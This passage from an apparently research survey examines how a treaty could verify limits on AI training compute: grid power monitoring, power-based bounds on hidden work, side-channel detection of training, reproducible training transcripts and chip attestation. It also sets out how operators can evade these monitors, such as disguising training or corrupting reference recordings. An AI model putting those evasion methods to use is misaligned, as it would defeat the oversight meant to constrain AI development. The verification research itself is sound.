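In under three weeks, an unmonitored cluster could thus finish a run that the coalition wanted to monitor, but it would need years for the largest prohibited runs. Several clusters working together could go faster, so searching for undeclared chips would still matter.

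Above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only methods on a whitelist that the coalition's technical body maintains. This requirement is unusual because it would shape AI design directly, whereas most verification rules would do so only by making some designs easier to check. But the list is meant to stop algorithms from improving, and a method could be approved without being easy to inspect.

### Searching for undeclared chips on the power grid

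Chips need electricity, and power companies already measure where it goes. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculated whether these measurements could reveal a cluster of just 16 H100s. Each chip in use, with its share of the server, draws about 1 kilowatt. With cooling, the cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households.

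No ordinary house uses that much power. Many businesses do, but they use much less at night. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had the nearly constant demand of a cluster that runs around the clock.

The Canadian utility BC Hydro has already found loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at some 4,000 sites, each of which drew 20 to 40 kilowatts by Parshall's estimate. BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

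The method can't directly pick out a cluster that shares a meter with a much larger consumer. Inspectors would have to visit sites that could plausibly host one, and Parshall estimates that many scenarios would require about 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many as the US workplace safety agency makes. Fewer sites could conceal a large cluster. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to disguise that.

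These estimates leave out power that a site generates off the grid, and they describe a country with abundant meter data. A rival state would have to get those data from the government it was checking or collect its own.

### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Inside a declared data centre, the verifier needs to know how much work the chips did. Every operation uses energy, so a meter on the supply cable ought to limit how many operations an operator could have hidden. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that the limit is loose. Over any period,

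energy used = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

The meter measures only total energy use. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's clock speed, all of which the operator controls. A few energy-intensive operations can therefore use as much energy as many low-energy ones.

Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of hidden work that a meter reading can't rule out, as a fraction of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. Hidden work has to fit within the energy that honest work might have used. It also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. So β is the smaller of these two quantities:

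h × (r₁ − r₂) / r₃ + b  and  (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the fraction of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₂ are the most and least energy a declared operation might need, and r₃ is the least a hidden operation might need. The term b allows for uncertainty about the overhead, and γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared work's.

On Nvidia A100 chips, the researchers measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules for a declared operation and as little as 0.51 for a hidden one. Their overhead measurements give a b of about 0.26, and the A100's fastest format gives a γ of 2. With these values, β peaks at 1.16, when declared work takes up 42 percent of capacity. At that point, the meter can't rule out hidden work exceeding the chip's full capacity in the declared format.

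That is a worst case, which combines several advantages for the operator that perhaps no real schedule of work could combine. But in a trial, the researchers hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity without pushing the reading above what honest work could produce. If the 10,000 chips in the example ran at full speed for 26 days, 41 percent of their output would be about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for a second run as large as the declared one. The 41 percent figure comes from a single chip under a lighter declared load, and Kimpson and colleagues offer no formula for a whole data centre.

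The limit tightens when the verifier knows more. If the verifier re-runs the declared work on trusted hardware and measures its energy, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.34. The verifier must also know the clock speed at which the operator's chips ran, and no method of establishing that speed is ready for use. Without knowing the clock speed, the worst case stays near 1. The researchers reach 0.059 by also assuming that the hidden work resembles the pieces of a real language model they measured and that the chip stays in active use throughout.

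### Recognising training from electrical signals

Electrical signals can also help a verifier work out what kind of job a chip is doing. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, and only training updates the weights.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for AI models that were new to it. The weight update was the most recognisable part of training.

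In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used measurements that chips report about themselves once a second, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, their software distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy.

The two accuracies are not directly comparable, because one is for sorting work into three categories on a single chip and the other is for answering a yes-or-no question on nine types. For a treaty, who controls the instrument matters more. The 98.2 percent holds only if the operator can't falsify the chip's reports. An inspector can own the current probe, but somebody has to install and guard it.

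At either accuracy, inspectors would get too many false flags to investigate them all. Rahman and Tajdari report that their software wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the half-minute samples that contained no training. A chip running only inference would produce 2,880 such samples a day, and about 88 false flags. A site with 10,000 such chips would produce nearly 900,000 false flags a day. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on certain programs. Inspectors could wait for several flags in a row before investigating, but they might then miss short periods of training.

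Both teams also tried disguising training as other work. Rahman and Tajdari designed their hardest disguises knowing fully how the detection software worked, and it recognised 43 to 87 percent of them when it had not encountered that disguise before. Gargiulo and Kulp detected at least 99 percent of training under three of their four disguises. Under the fourth, they detected only 48 to 88 percent, until an additional test raised that to at least 98 percent. Their disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, and a developer in a race might find that slowdown harder to accept than the risk of getting caught.

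Nobody has yet tried to detect training from the power consumption of a real data centre, but *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated it. When many chips train a model together, they calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power consumption rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In the simulation, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Of the eight disguises tested, only one defeated the method over short periods. It hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, this disguise also took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. The method detects the rhythm rather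 than training itself, so other machinery with a similar cycle would also set it off.

### Comparing chips with their declared work

A verifier who can't anticipate every disguise can record what the declared work looks like and flag anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings from one H200 running a small language model (168 million parameters). The monitoring software learned the electrical signatures of three declared activities: reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle. It received no examples of a model being trained.

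On the test day, Kimpson inserted 192 episodes of training into the declared inference, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor detected all 188 that the recording had not cut short, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for most of that time and generated answers for less than half an hour, so the data can't rule out a false-alarm rate of six an hour on a busy chip.

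The check depends on the reference recording, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. When the reference lacked a declared activity, the monitor raised the alarm almost continuously during that activity, so inspectors would notice the fault. Other faults gave no warning. With one defective reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and, like a working monitor, raised no alarm during declared work. An honest omission or an operator who corrupts the recording can cause such a failure.

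Kimpson advises inspectors to ensure that no training takes place during the recording, and later to test the monitor with training they know about. A monitor that passes this test may still miss training that looks more like the declared work. The recording also has to cover several sessions, because a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29 percent of the same inference work on other days.

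An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. In the tests, ordinary scientific calculations set off the alarm almost continuously, so inspectors would have to treat it as a reason to ask questions, as nuclear inspectors do with an anomaly in a plant's records.

### Algorithmic progress erodes a fixed threshold

Even perfect counting can't keep a fixed compute threshold meaningful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty that capped training at 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed most of those models. The figure appears in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which is mainly about pretraining loss as an alternative measure.

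On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous commenter backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) noted that the figure includes post-training and called it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Since June, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for regulating large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left July's Hugging Face incident outside the rules. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

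Lowering the threshold makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. To keep AI systems at the same level of ability, a cap of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ within three years. A run at the original cap would occupy 20,000 H200s for nearly five months, while a run at the new cap would need only about 740 for the same time. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for runs that use thousands of chips, so runs at the cap would become too small for those methods in the third year.

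The limit on unmonitored clusters would shrink just as quickly, from 16 H100s to five after one year and less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

Scher and colleagues conclude that a limit on training can't last unless the coalition also restricts research into better algorithms. They would check those restrictions through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence on the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. Counting chips would contribute little to those checks. Their draft lets the director of the coalition's technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

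A low threshold may erode more slowly than the threefold figure suggests. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. Developers who could train only small models would then benefit less from frontier research, but they would have a strong motive to look for improvements that work at small scale.

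### What accounting asks of a system's design

To account for compute, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that each AI company log every hour of chip time. For research jobs, the log would record who started the job, when, on what type of chip, and with what code and data. For inference, it would also record the model and whether the output fed into training. The company would convert the hours to a common unit, sort them by purpose, estimate how much capacity was idle, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them.

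Some of this is happening without a treaty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its computing power, and the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data.

Dean and Larsen think that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies were under pressure to cheat. That may still be too much for a treaty with a fixed cap. A site with 20,000 H200s can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, and 6 percent of that is 1.5 × 10²⁵, more than enough for the run of 9 × 10²⁴ in the example. As developers buy more chips, the same percentage error would allow larger hidden runs. The verifier would need other evidence to reduce the error, such as electrical measurements or network taps.

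An operator could make that evidence easier to interpret. Locking the chips' clock speed and declaring the number format would supply facts that a power meter can't. Keeping the chips busy with declared work would reduce the possible hidden work, which falls to zero in the formula for β as h approaches one. Training in step across a whole site would preserve the rhythm that a meter can detect. An operator that ran only a few kinds of work on each cluster would also have fewer signatures to declare and record.

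These choices concern how an operator schedules and documents work rather than the model itself, but they would still restrict the developer. Reinforcement learning mixes inference and training in one job, so a rule that kept the two on separate clusters would conflict with a standard way of improving models. The electrical studies measured the burden of hiding training, but not how much of a burden it would be for an honest operator to make its work easy to recognise.

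## Proof of training: records that let a verifier re-run part of the work

Compute accounting can show that a developer's chips had time for the declared run and little else, but not that this run produced the model the developer now uses. To check the model's origin, a verifier needs a training transcript, a record detailed enough for someone else to repeat any part of the run and compare the results.

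### Committing, sampling and re-running

Suppose the prover is about to train the model from the last section, which has 100 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens. It records the code, the settings, the training data in the order the program will read them, and the random seed. A seed is a number from which a program generates all its random choices, so a second run with the same seed makes the same choices. During training, the program regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the other numbers it needs to continue from that point. Developers already save checkpoints so they can resume after a crash. If the prover saves 10,000 of them at equal intervals, they divide the run into 10,000 segments of 1.5 billion tokens each.

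The prover keeps these files and gives the verifier only commitments to them. After training, the verifier picks segments at random. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes re-running them on a cluster of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. For each segment, the prover loads the code, the data and the starting checkpoint. The cluster confirms that these match the commitments, re-runs the segment, compares the resulting weights with the next checkpoint, and releases only the verdict.

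Each segment starts where the previous one ended, so a run with a genuine starting point and genuine segments is genuine throughout. The verifier can't afford to check every segment, but a sample goes a long way. If a share f of the segments is false, n random checks will catch at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the segments are false, a single check has a 99 percent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so the verifier catches the prover about 95 percent of the time.

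| Share of segments that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 10% |

The run took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a segment takes 9 × 10²⁰, or about six hours on 100 chips at the speed assumed earlier. Checking 300 segments would repeat 3 percent of the original work and occupy those 100 chips for 78 days, or 1,000 chips for eight days. The number of checks depends on the share of false segments, not the length of the run, so shorter segments reduce the computation needed for inspection. But they also require more checkpoints, and Shavit expects each to take up terabytes. At one terabyte each, 10,000 checkpoints would fill 10 petabytes, which the prover would have to keep until the verifier had finished.

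The 95 percent figure depends on several conditions. The prover must commit to every segment before learning which ones the verifier will check, and must have no way to predict or influence the choice. Re-running a false segment must always expose it. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would catch the prover 78 percent of the time. Honest segments must also almost never fail. If 1 percent of them failed by accident, 300 checks would turn up at least one failure in 95 percent of honest runs.

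Sampling is also likely to catch cheating only if the prover has falsified a fair number of segments. If a single segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks would miss it 97 percent of the time. That segment could matter a great deal, because a false record can leave out any amount of training between two checkpoints. Sampling therefore needs to be combined with tests that take little enough compute to run on every segment, and with compute accounting, which might reveal the extra chip time.

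### From ownership disputes to treaties

The idea of checking training this way began with the commercial problem of how an owner can prove who trained a stolen model. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) reasoned in *Proof-of-Learning* that only the real trainer would have the intermediate weights. In their scheme, the trainer logs checkpoints, the settings, and which examples each step used, with a hash of those examples. The verifier re-runs the segments in which the weights changed most, where a forger's shortcuts would be easiest to spot, and accepts the proof if the results are close enough to the logged checkpoints.

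The method was tested on two small image-recognition models. Saving a checkpoint once per pass through the data was enough, so a trainer who already did that needed no extra storage. The proof was meant to show that the trainer had done the work, and to stop anyone from faking it with less computation than the training had taken.

Shavit notes that later researchers found ways to forge early versions of these proofs. A state hiding a prohibited run from treaty verifiers is a stronger opponent, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on a convincing fake than it spent on the training.

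Shavit responded by tying the transcript to physical chips. At random moments, each chip's built-in software would record a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and for each recorded hash the prover would have to produce a transcript of a training run that passed through those weights. Shavit estimated that inspectors would need to examine 232,000 chips a year, out of 10 million worldwide, to have a 90 percent chance of finding any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its completion. At 1,000 chips per inspector a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit did not build or test the scheme, and it relies on the chips recording hashes correctly.

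Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) then worked on the transcript itself in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They wanted to establish which data had produced a model, even if the prover had plenty of computing power. They made two main changes.

One was to take away the prover's freedom to choose a convenient starting point or data order. Their program calculates the random seed from hashes of all the training examples, and the seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing even one example changes the seed, so a forger who adjusted the data to fit a known model would get a different starting point and data order, and the adjusted data would no longer fit.

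The other was a test that requires no retraining. Language models briefly do better on text they have just trained on. The verifier can sample a little of each segment's data and measure the model's error on it at successive checkpoints, using text held back from training as a baseline. If the record is genuine, the model's advantage on the sample peaks at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and in public models with up to a billion weights. Their new tests took 1.3 percent as much computation as the training when the verifier sampled 1 percent of the data, not counting any re-running of suspicious segments.

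The memorisation test is less useful for enforcing a cap on training, though, because it mainly detects data that a prover claimed to use but skipped. In the experiments, it distinguished honest segments from ones that omitted as little as 5 percent of their data. A prover evading a cap would want to hide extra training, and the verifier can't test a model on data it doesn't know about. When the researchers added undeclared data to one segment, the memorisation test didn't detect it. However, the weights had moved unusually far during that segment, and re-running it confirmed the discrepancy. Small additions in a few segments would still go undetected. These would hardly affect a count of operations, but they matter for rules about what a model may learn from, since a few examples can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

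Two schemes from 2026 address a different worry, that scientists can no longer trust one another's published results. The scheme in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) records a short fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a few randomly chosen updates. On a model with 2.02 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a deliberately scrambled program that signs the records. That may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but under a treaty, a state could have an intelligence agency try to tamper with the program.

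*SciCheck* (Nguyen and G., 2026) combines spot-checks with a statistical comparison against the verifier's own training run. The spot-checks take under 1.5 seconds per submission. The complete procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources needed to retrain the model, mostly because of the verifier's own run. No inspectorate could do such a run for a frontier model, so it is encouraging that the spot-checks account for most of the accuracy.

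### Why honest re-runs disagree

All these schemes compare a re-run with a record, but an honest re-run may not match exactly because of rounding. Computers store decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which a program adds numbers can affect the total.

In the standard 64-bit format, known as double precision, the numbers 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1 can add up to 1 or 0, depending on the order in which a computer adds them. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. If the computer adds −10¹⁶ and 1 first, the exact answer is −9,999,999,999,999,999, but it rounds this back to −10¹⁶ because the format can store only even numbers at that size. Adding 10¹⁶ then gives 0.

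An AI chip splits long sums among thousands of small processors and combines their partial results. Different types of chip split the sums differently, so their rounding errors differ. The results usually differ only in the last digits, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the differences grow.

Jia and colleagues measured this growth on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. Re-running a single step gave an error of about 0.001. Re-running all 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and data order, gave an error of about 0.96, which means the repeat ended up almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. This is another reason to check short segments that each start from a saved checkpoint.

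The simplest remedy is to accept any re-run result within a set tolerance of the original. The tolerance has to be loose enough for honest provers to pass, which leaves room for tampering. If the re-run is bit-exact, the verifier can compare hashes instead.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) got identical results when they repeated training on three types of Nvidia chip. Their program calculates with more digits than the finished model needs, then rounds after each intermediate step, which removes most of the discrepancies between chips. Rounding alone fails when two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the program were rounding to whole numbers, one chip might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while another got 2.5001 and rounded up to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded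 in close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

With these records, the auditor can repeat the whole run and get identical weights. If the final hashes differ, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. Twenty comparisons are enough to find the first disagreement among a million checkpoints. A judge then has to re-run only the work between two neighbouring checkpoints to see who is right. Two rival states might find that useful, because a neutral cluster could check an accusation by repeating one short calculation.

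The researchers got exact matches when training an image model with 23 million weights and when fine-tuning (further training) a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. Their prototype took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The slowdown could be greater for a frontier developer, because large models usually train in short number formats and this method needs a longer, slower one.

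Storage looks like a bigger obstacle. The rounding record for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes for each step of only 512 tokens. At that rate, training on 15 trillion tokens would produce nearly 600 petabytes of records, even for a model that small. Almost all of those records would be unnecessary, because the auditor needed only about 20 of the roughly 90 million choices recorded at each step. Srivastava and colleagues hope to predict which choices matter, but have not yet done so.

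The alternative is to make every chip add in the same order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights this way in *OPEN-1B*. Anyone can re-run a single training step on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get exactly the same numbers. The developers also had to make all the machines generate the same random numbers. Apple's graphics chips treat the tiniest values as zero, so the other machines had to do the same. The order of the data doesn't depend on the number of chips, so one machine can repeat what a cluster did.

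Fixing the order of addition slows the chips, because they can't use whichever order is fastest. Donaghy and colleagues also published everything, including the full pretraining data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and invited volunteers to help audit the work. Their model is the clearest demonstration so far of reproducible pretraining, but it doesn't show how to combine reproducibility with secrecy.

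### Auditing a secret model block by block

A customer who pays a cloud company to fine-tune a proprietary model is in a similar position to a treaty verifier, because the company won't reveal the weights. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) offers a way to audit such fine-tuning in small pieces.

A language model passes its input through a sequence of layers. The method divides training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive training steps. During training, the company saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends the customer their hashes. Afterwards, the customer chooses blocks to check. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor that can prove what program it is running, recalculates each chosen block on the company's premises and reports whether it matches. Each block is small enough to fit in the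 enclave even when the whole model isn't.

For models with 8 billion and 14 billion weights, this added between 11 and 36 percent to the training time, with larger blocks adding less. The 14-billion-weight model needed between 179 and 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples, so fine-tuning on 100,000 examples would need at least 9 terabytes.

The method accepts small rounding differences. Jin and colleagues tested whether someone could exploit that tolerance to corrupt a model's weights, and found that a successful change had to be orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error. This is good evidence for using a tolerance when checking short stretches of training, at least against the kinds of tampering they tried.

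The number of blocks the customer must check depends on how the company cheats. If the company skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5 percent of the blocks would catch it 87 percent of the time, by the researchers' calculation. If it altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half of the blocks would give the customer only a 50 to 75 percent chance of catching it. The researchers advise starting the checks only after training ends, because earlier audits could reveal which blocks the customer tends to choose.

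### Frontier scale and live tools

No published test appears to come close to frontier scale. The largest pretraining test described here used a model with about 2 billion weights, and the test on a 14-billion-weight model covered only fine-tuning. By the rule of thumb, the GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues checked took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 15 million times larger.

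Some of the results suggest that size itself may not be the main difficulty. The memorisation effect was clearer in larger models, and for the same block size the block-by-block audit added proportionally less time to the 14-billion-weight model than to the smaller one. The method's total cost also grows only in proportion to the amount of training. (Zero-knowledge proofs of training, which would need no re-running at all, are still far too slow for models of this size.)

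Equipment may be a harder problem. Choi and colleagues note that the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce the prover's segments, which could be difficult if the prover uses rare or proprietary chips. A rival state would also need to be satisfied that nobody had tampered with the trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues say that such clusters still have to be built, and that researchers have not yet solved the problem of detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

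In reinforcement learning, the prover can't commit to all the data before training starts, as it can in pretraining, because the model generates its practice attempts during training. Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their method for this reason, and Shavit leaves it as an open question.

A developer could still commit to each batch of attempts before using it to update the weights. A verifier could then re-run the update to check that it follows from those attempts. This would not show that the declared model produced the attempts, and checking that would require reproducible inference.

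Live tools make the record harder to check. During training, a model may search the web, run programs or send requests to other companies' services. The same search six months later may return different pages, so the re-run has to use saved replies. A verifier can then confirm that the new weights follow from those replies, but not that the replies were real. For some tools, the developer could save a copy of the whole software environment and run it again, but nobody can do that for the live internet.

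How much the authenticity of search results matters depends on the rule. A verifier enforcing a cap on operations may not need to check it, but does need to know how many attempts the model generated, including those the developer discarded. A transcript that listed only the attempts used to update the weights could leave out much of the computing. The developer would have to log every attempt, and the verifier would have to compare the total with the chips' recorded activity.

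### What a transcript asks of a training pipeline

Choi and colleagues say the only changes their method requires to the training process are fixing the starting weights and data order with seeds, and saving the seeds. In practice, the prover would also need to keep the exact versions of its software, the settings at every step, and checkpoints complete enough to resume from. It would have to commit to these records on schedule and store them until the inspectors were done. If the model started from an older one, the older model would also need a transcript, as Jia and colleagues require.

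During large training runs, engineers often restart after crashes, return to an earlier checkpoint when the error suddenly jumps, or change the mix of data. A transcript has to include each of these decisions and any work the engineers abandoned, since the chips performed those operations too. This requirement would favour developers who make such changes through code that leaves a record over those who make them by hand.

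For a bit-exact re-run, the developer also has to fix the order of every sum or store a record of rounding choices, and must avoid any operation that its software can't repeat exactly. Jin and colleagues found such operations in one of their image models and had to put the affected layers in separate blocks, with checkpoints at every block boundary. A developer choosing between two otherwise similar layers would have a reason to pick the repeatable one.

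Most of these requirements affect the software around the model, not its design. But Donaghy and colleagues slightly changed their model's architecture, partly to make training reproducible and partly to keep it stable with 8-bit numbers.

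## Attestation by chips and monitoring devices beside them

The prover writes its own training transcript, so a verifier who re-runs parts of it can confirm that the declared work is genuine but learns little about what else the chips did. Evidence about undeclared work has to come from a source the prover can't edit, such as the chip itself or a separate device attached to the cables around it.

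### How a chip attests to its software

Attestation depends on digital signatures. A signer has two matching numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed a particular file, and that nobody has changed the file since.

Attestation begins in the factory, where the maker builds a different private key into each chip, in circuits that ordinary software can't read. The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which outsiders can use to check that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

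When the chip starts up, it first runs a small program that the maker has fixed permanently in the silicon. This program checks the signature on the next program before running it, and each program does the same for the one after it until the system software is running. This process, called secure boot, stops the owner from loading system software that the maker or another approved party hasn't signed.

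The chip also measures what it loads, which means that it hashes each program and folds the result into a running record:

new measurement = H(old measurement, H(program just loaded))

Here H is a hash function. After three programs load, the measurement depends on all three and their order. Software can add to the record but can't reset it, so a program can't erase the trace of one that loaded earlier.

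To check the chip, the verifier sends it a new random number. The chip signs a short report containing the measurement and that number. The number prevents the prover from reusing an earlier report made when the chip was running approved software. The verifier checks the maker's certificate, the signature and the random number, then compares the measurement with one it has calculated from its own copy of the approved programs.

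If everything matches, a genuine chip loaded exactly those programs. The match doesn't show whether the programs obey the treaty, because a hash identifies a program without describing what it does. The approved program might be a general training tool that will train a model of any size on any data. To enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the attested software would have to count operations, or record hashes of the weights as Shavit proposed. Someone would also have to read its code and convince both governments that it counts correctly. If they missed a bug, the measurement would still match. Even with trustworthy system software, a verifier needs a way to check the job's own code, and to find the model and data in memory, when the prover may have disguised them. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

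Each report also covers only one chip, so someone has to add up 20,000 reports for a site with 20,000 chips. The total leaves out any hidden chips, because they send no reports.

### Confidential computing and governable chips

Some of this technology is already in commercial use. The secure enclave in the block-by-block audit of fine-tuning was a trusted execution environment, which hides its code and data even from the machine's owner. Confidential computing runs private work in such an environment and uses attestation to show the customer which program is handling it.

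*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant commercial product for overseeing AI because the AI chip itself has a trusted execution environment. The survey also concludes that the technology needs more research and development before governments could depend on it, partly because the chip's basic cryptography is built into the hardware. If a cryptographic method becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the chip.

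Several proposals would have chips do more than report. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, suggested a security module that could slow the chip down if it lacked an up-to-date licence. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a secure processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor would check the data going in and out against agreed rules, which the parties could update later. Its design would be public so that either side could examine it, and the processor would confirm compliance without revealing what the chip was computing.

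Hardware that can block a prohibited job would enforce a treaty as well as verify it. Whoever controls the rules could then switch off another country's computing, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Why rivals would distrust the chip's maker

Trusting an attestation requires trusting the company that made the chip. A maker that keeps copies of its chips' private keys, or certifies a key that isn't in any chip, can produce a report that passes verification but describes software that never ran.

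If a Chinese data centre uses American chips, the Chinese government has to consider whether the American government made the manufacturer build in a backdoor. If it uses Chinese chips, the American government has to consider whether the manufacturer is helping to forge the reports. American export controls encourage China to make its own chips, so the second problem will probably become more common. Confidential computing solves neither problem, because engineers designed it for customers who distrust the cloud company but trust the chip's maker. Researchers have also broken the security of commercial trusted hardware.

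One possible remedy, which Baker and colleagues include among their research problems, is to scan a chip's physical layout and check it against a published design. Scanning may not be enough, however, for a reason Cankaya gives in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers have shown that someone in the factory can sabotage a chip without adding parts or changing its layout, and that this is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also notes that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rivals could both trust. They have succeeded only with extremely simple chips, whereas an AI chip has billions of components.

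Cankaya concludes from this that the field should give much lower priority to building AI chips that two rivals can both trust. The flexHEG proposal assumes instead that open designs and good enclosures can create such trust. Nobody has settled the disagreement by experiment. But a treaty that had to begin soon would cover chips already in data centres, and neither side can go back and supervise their manufacture.

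### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues would not rely on the chip alone. Each of their six layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Logs of what each chip ran | Rivals may not trust the maker, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips, to compare with declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
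| Analogue sensors | Readings such as power use, to compare with re-executed work | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people are in on the violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Evidence from informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other countries can't easily check it |

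The three layers that depend on people need the least preparation and little new technology. The chip's own features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Devices outside the chip are the best prospect for existing hardware. However, Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computing can be hidden, so the sensor layer also requires re-execution.

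Using several layers raises the chance of exposing a violation. If each layer had a 40 percent chance of exposing one (an invented figure) and the layers failed independently, three layers would expose it 78 percent of the time and six would do so 95 percent of the time. In practice, some would fail together. Taps and sensors both need a trusted cluster for analysis, for example, so anyone who corrupted a shared cluster would weaken both. A careful violator would also operate where the fewest layers work well. If five of them work well only in declared data centres, and intelligence agencies alone look for hidden ones, a violator who builds a hidden data centre faces a 40 percent chance of exposure.

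Baker and colleagues judge that only on-chip features and network taps might work for small deployments of powerful models as well as large ones. Small deployments could fall within a sensor's margin of error, and they need too few people for whistleblowing to be likely. On-chip features and network taps become more valuable if algorithmic progress forces a treaty's thresholds down.

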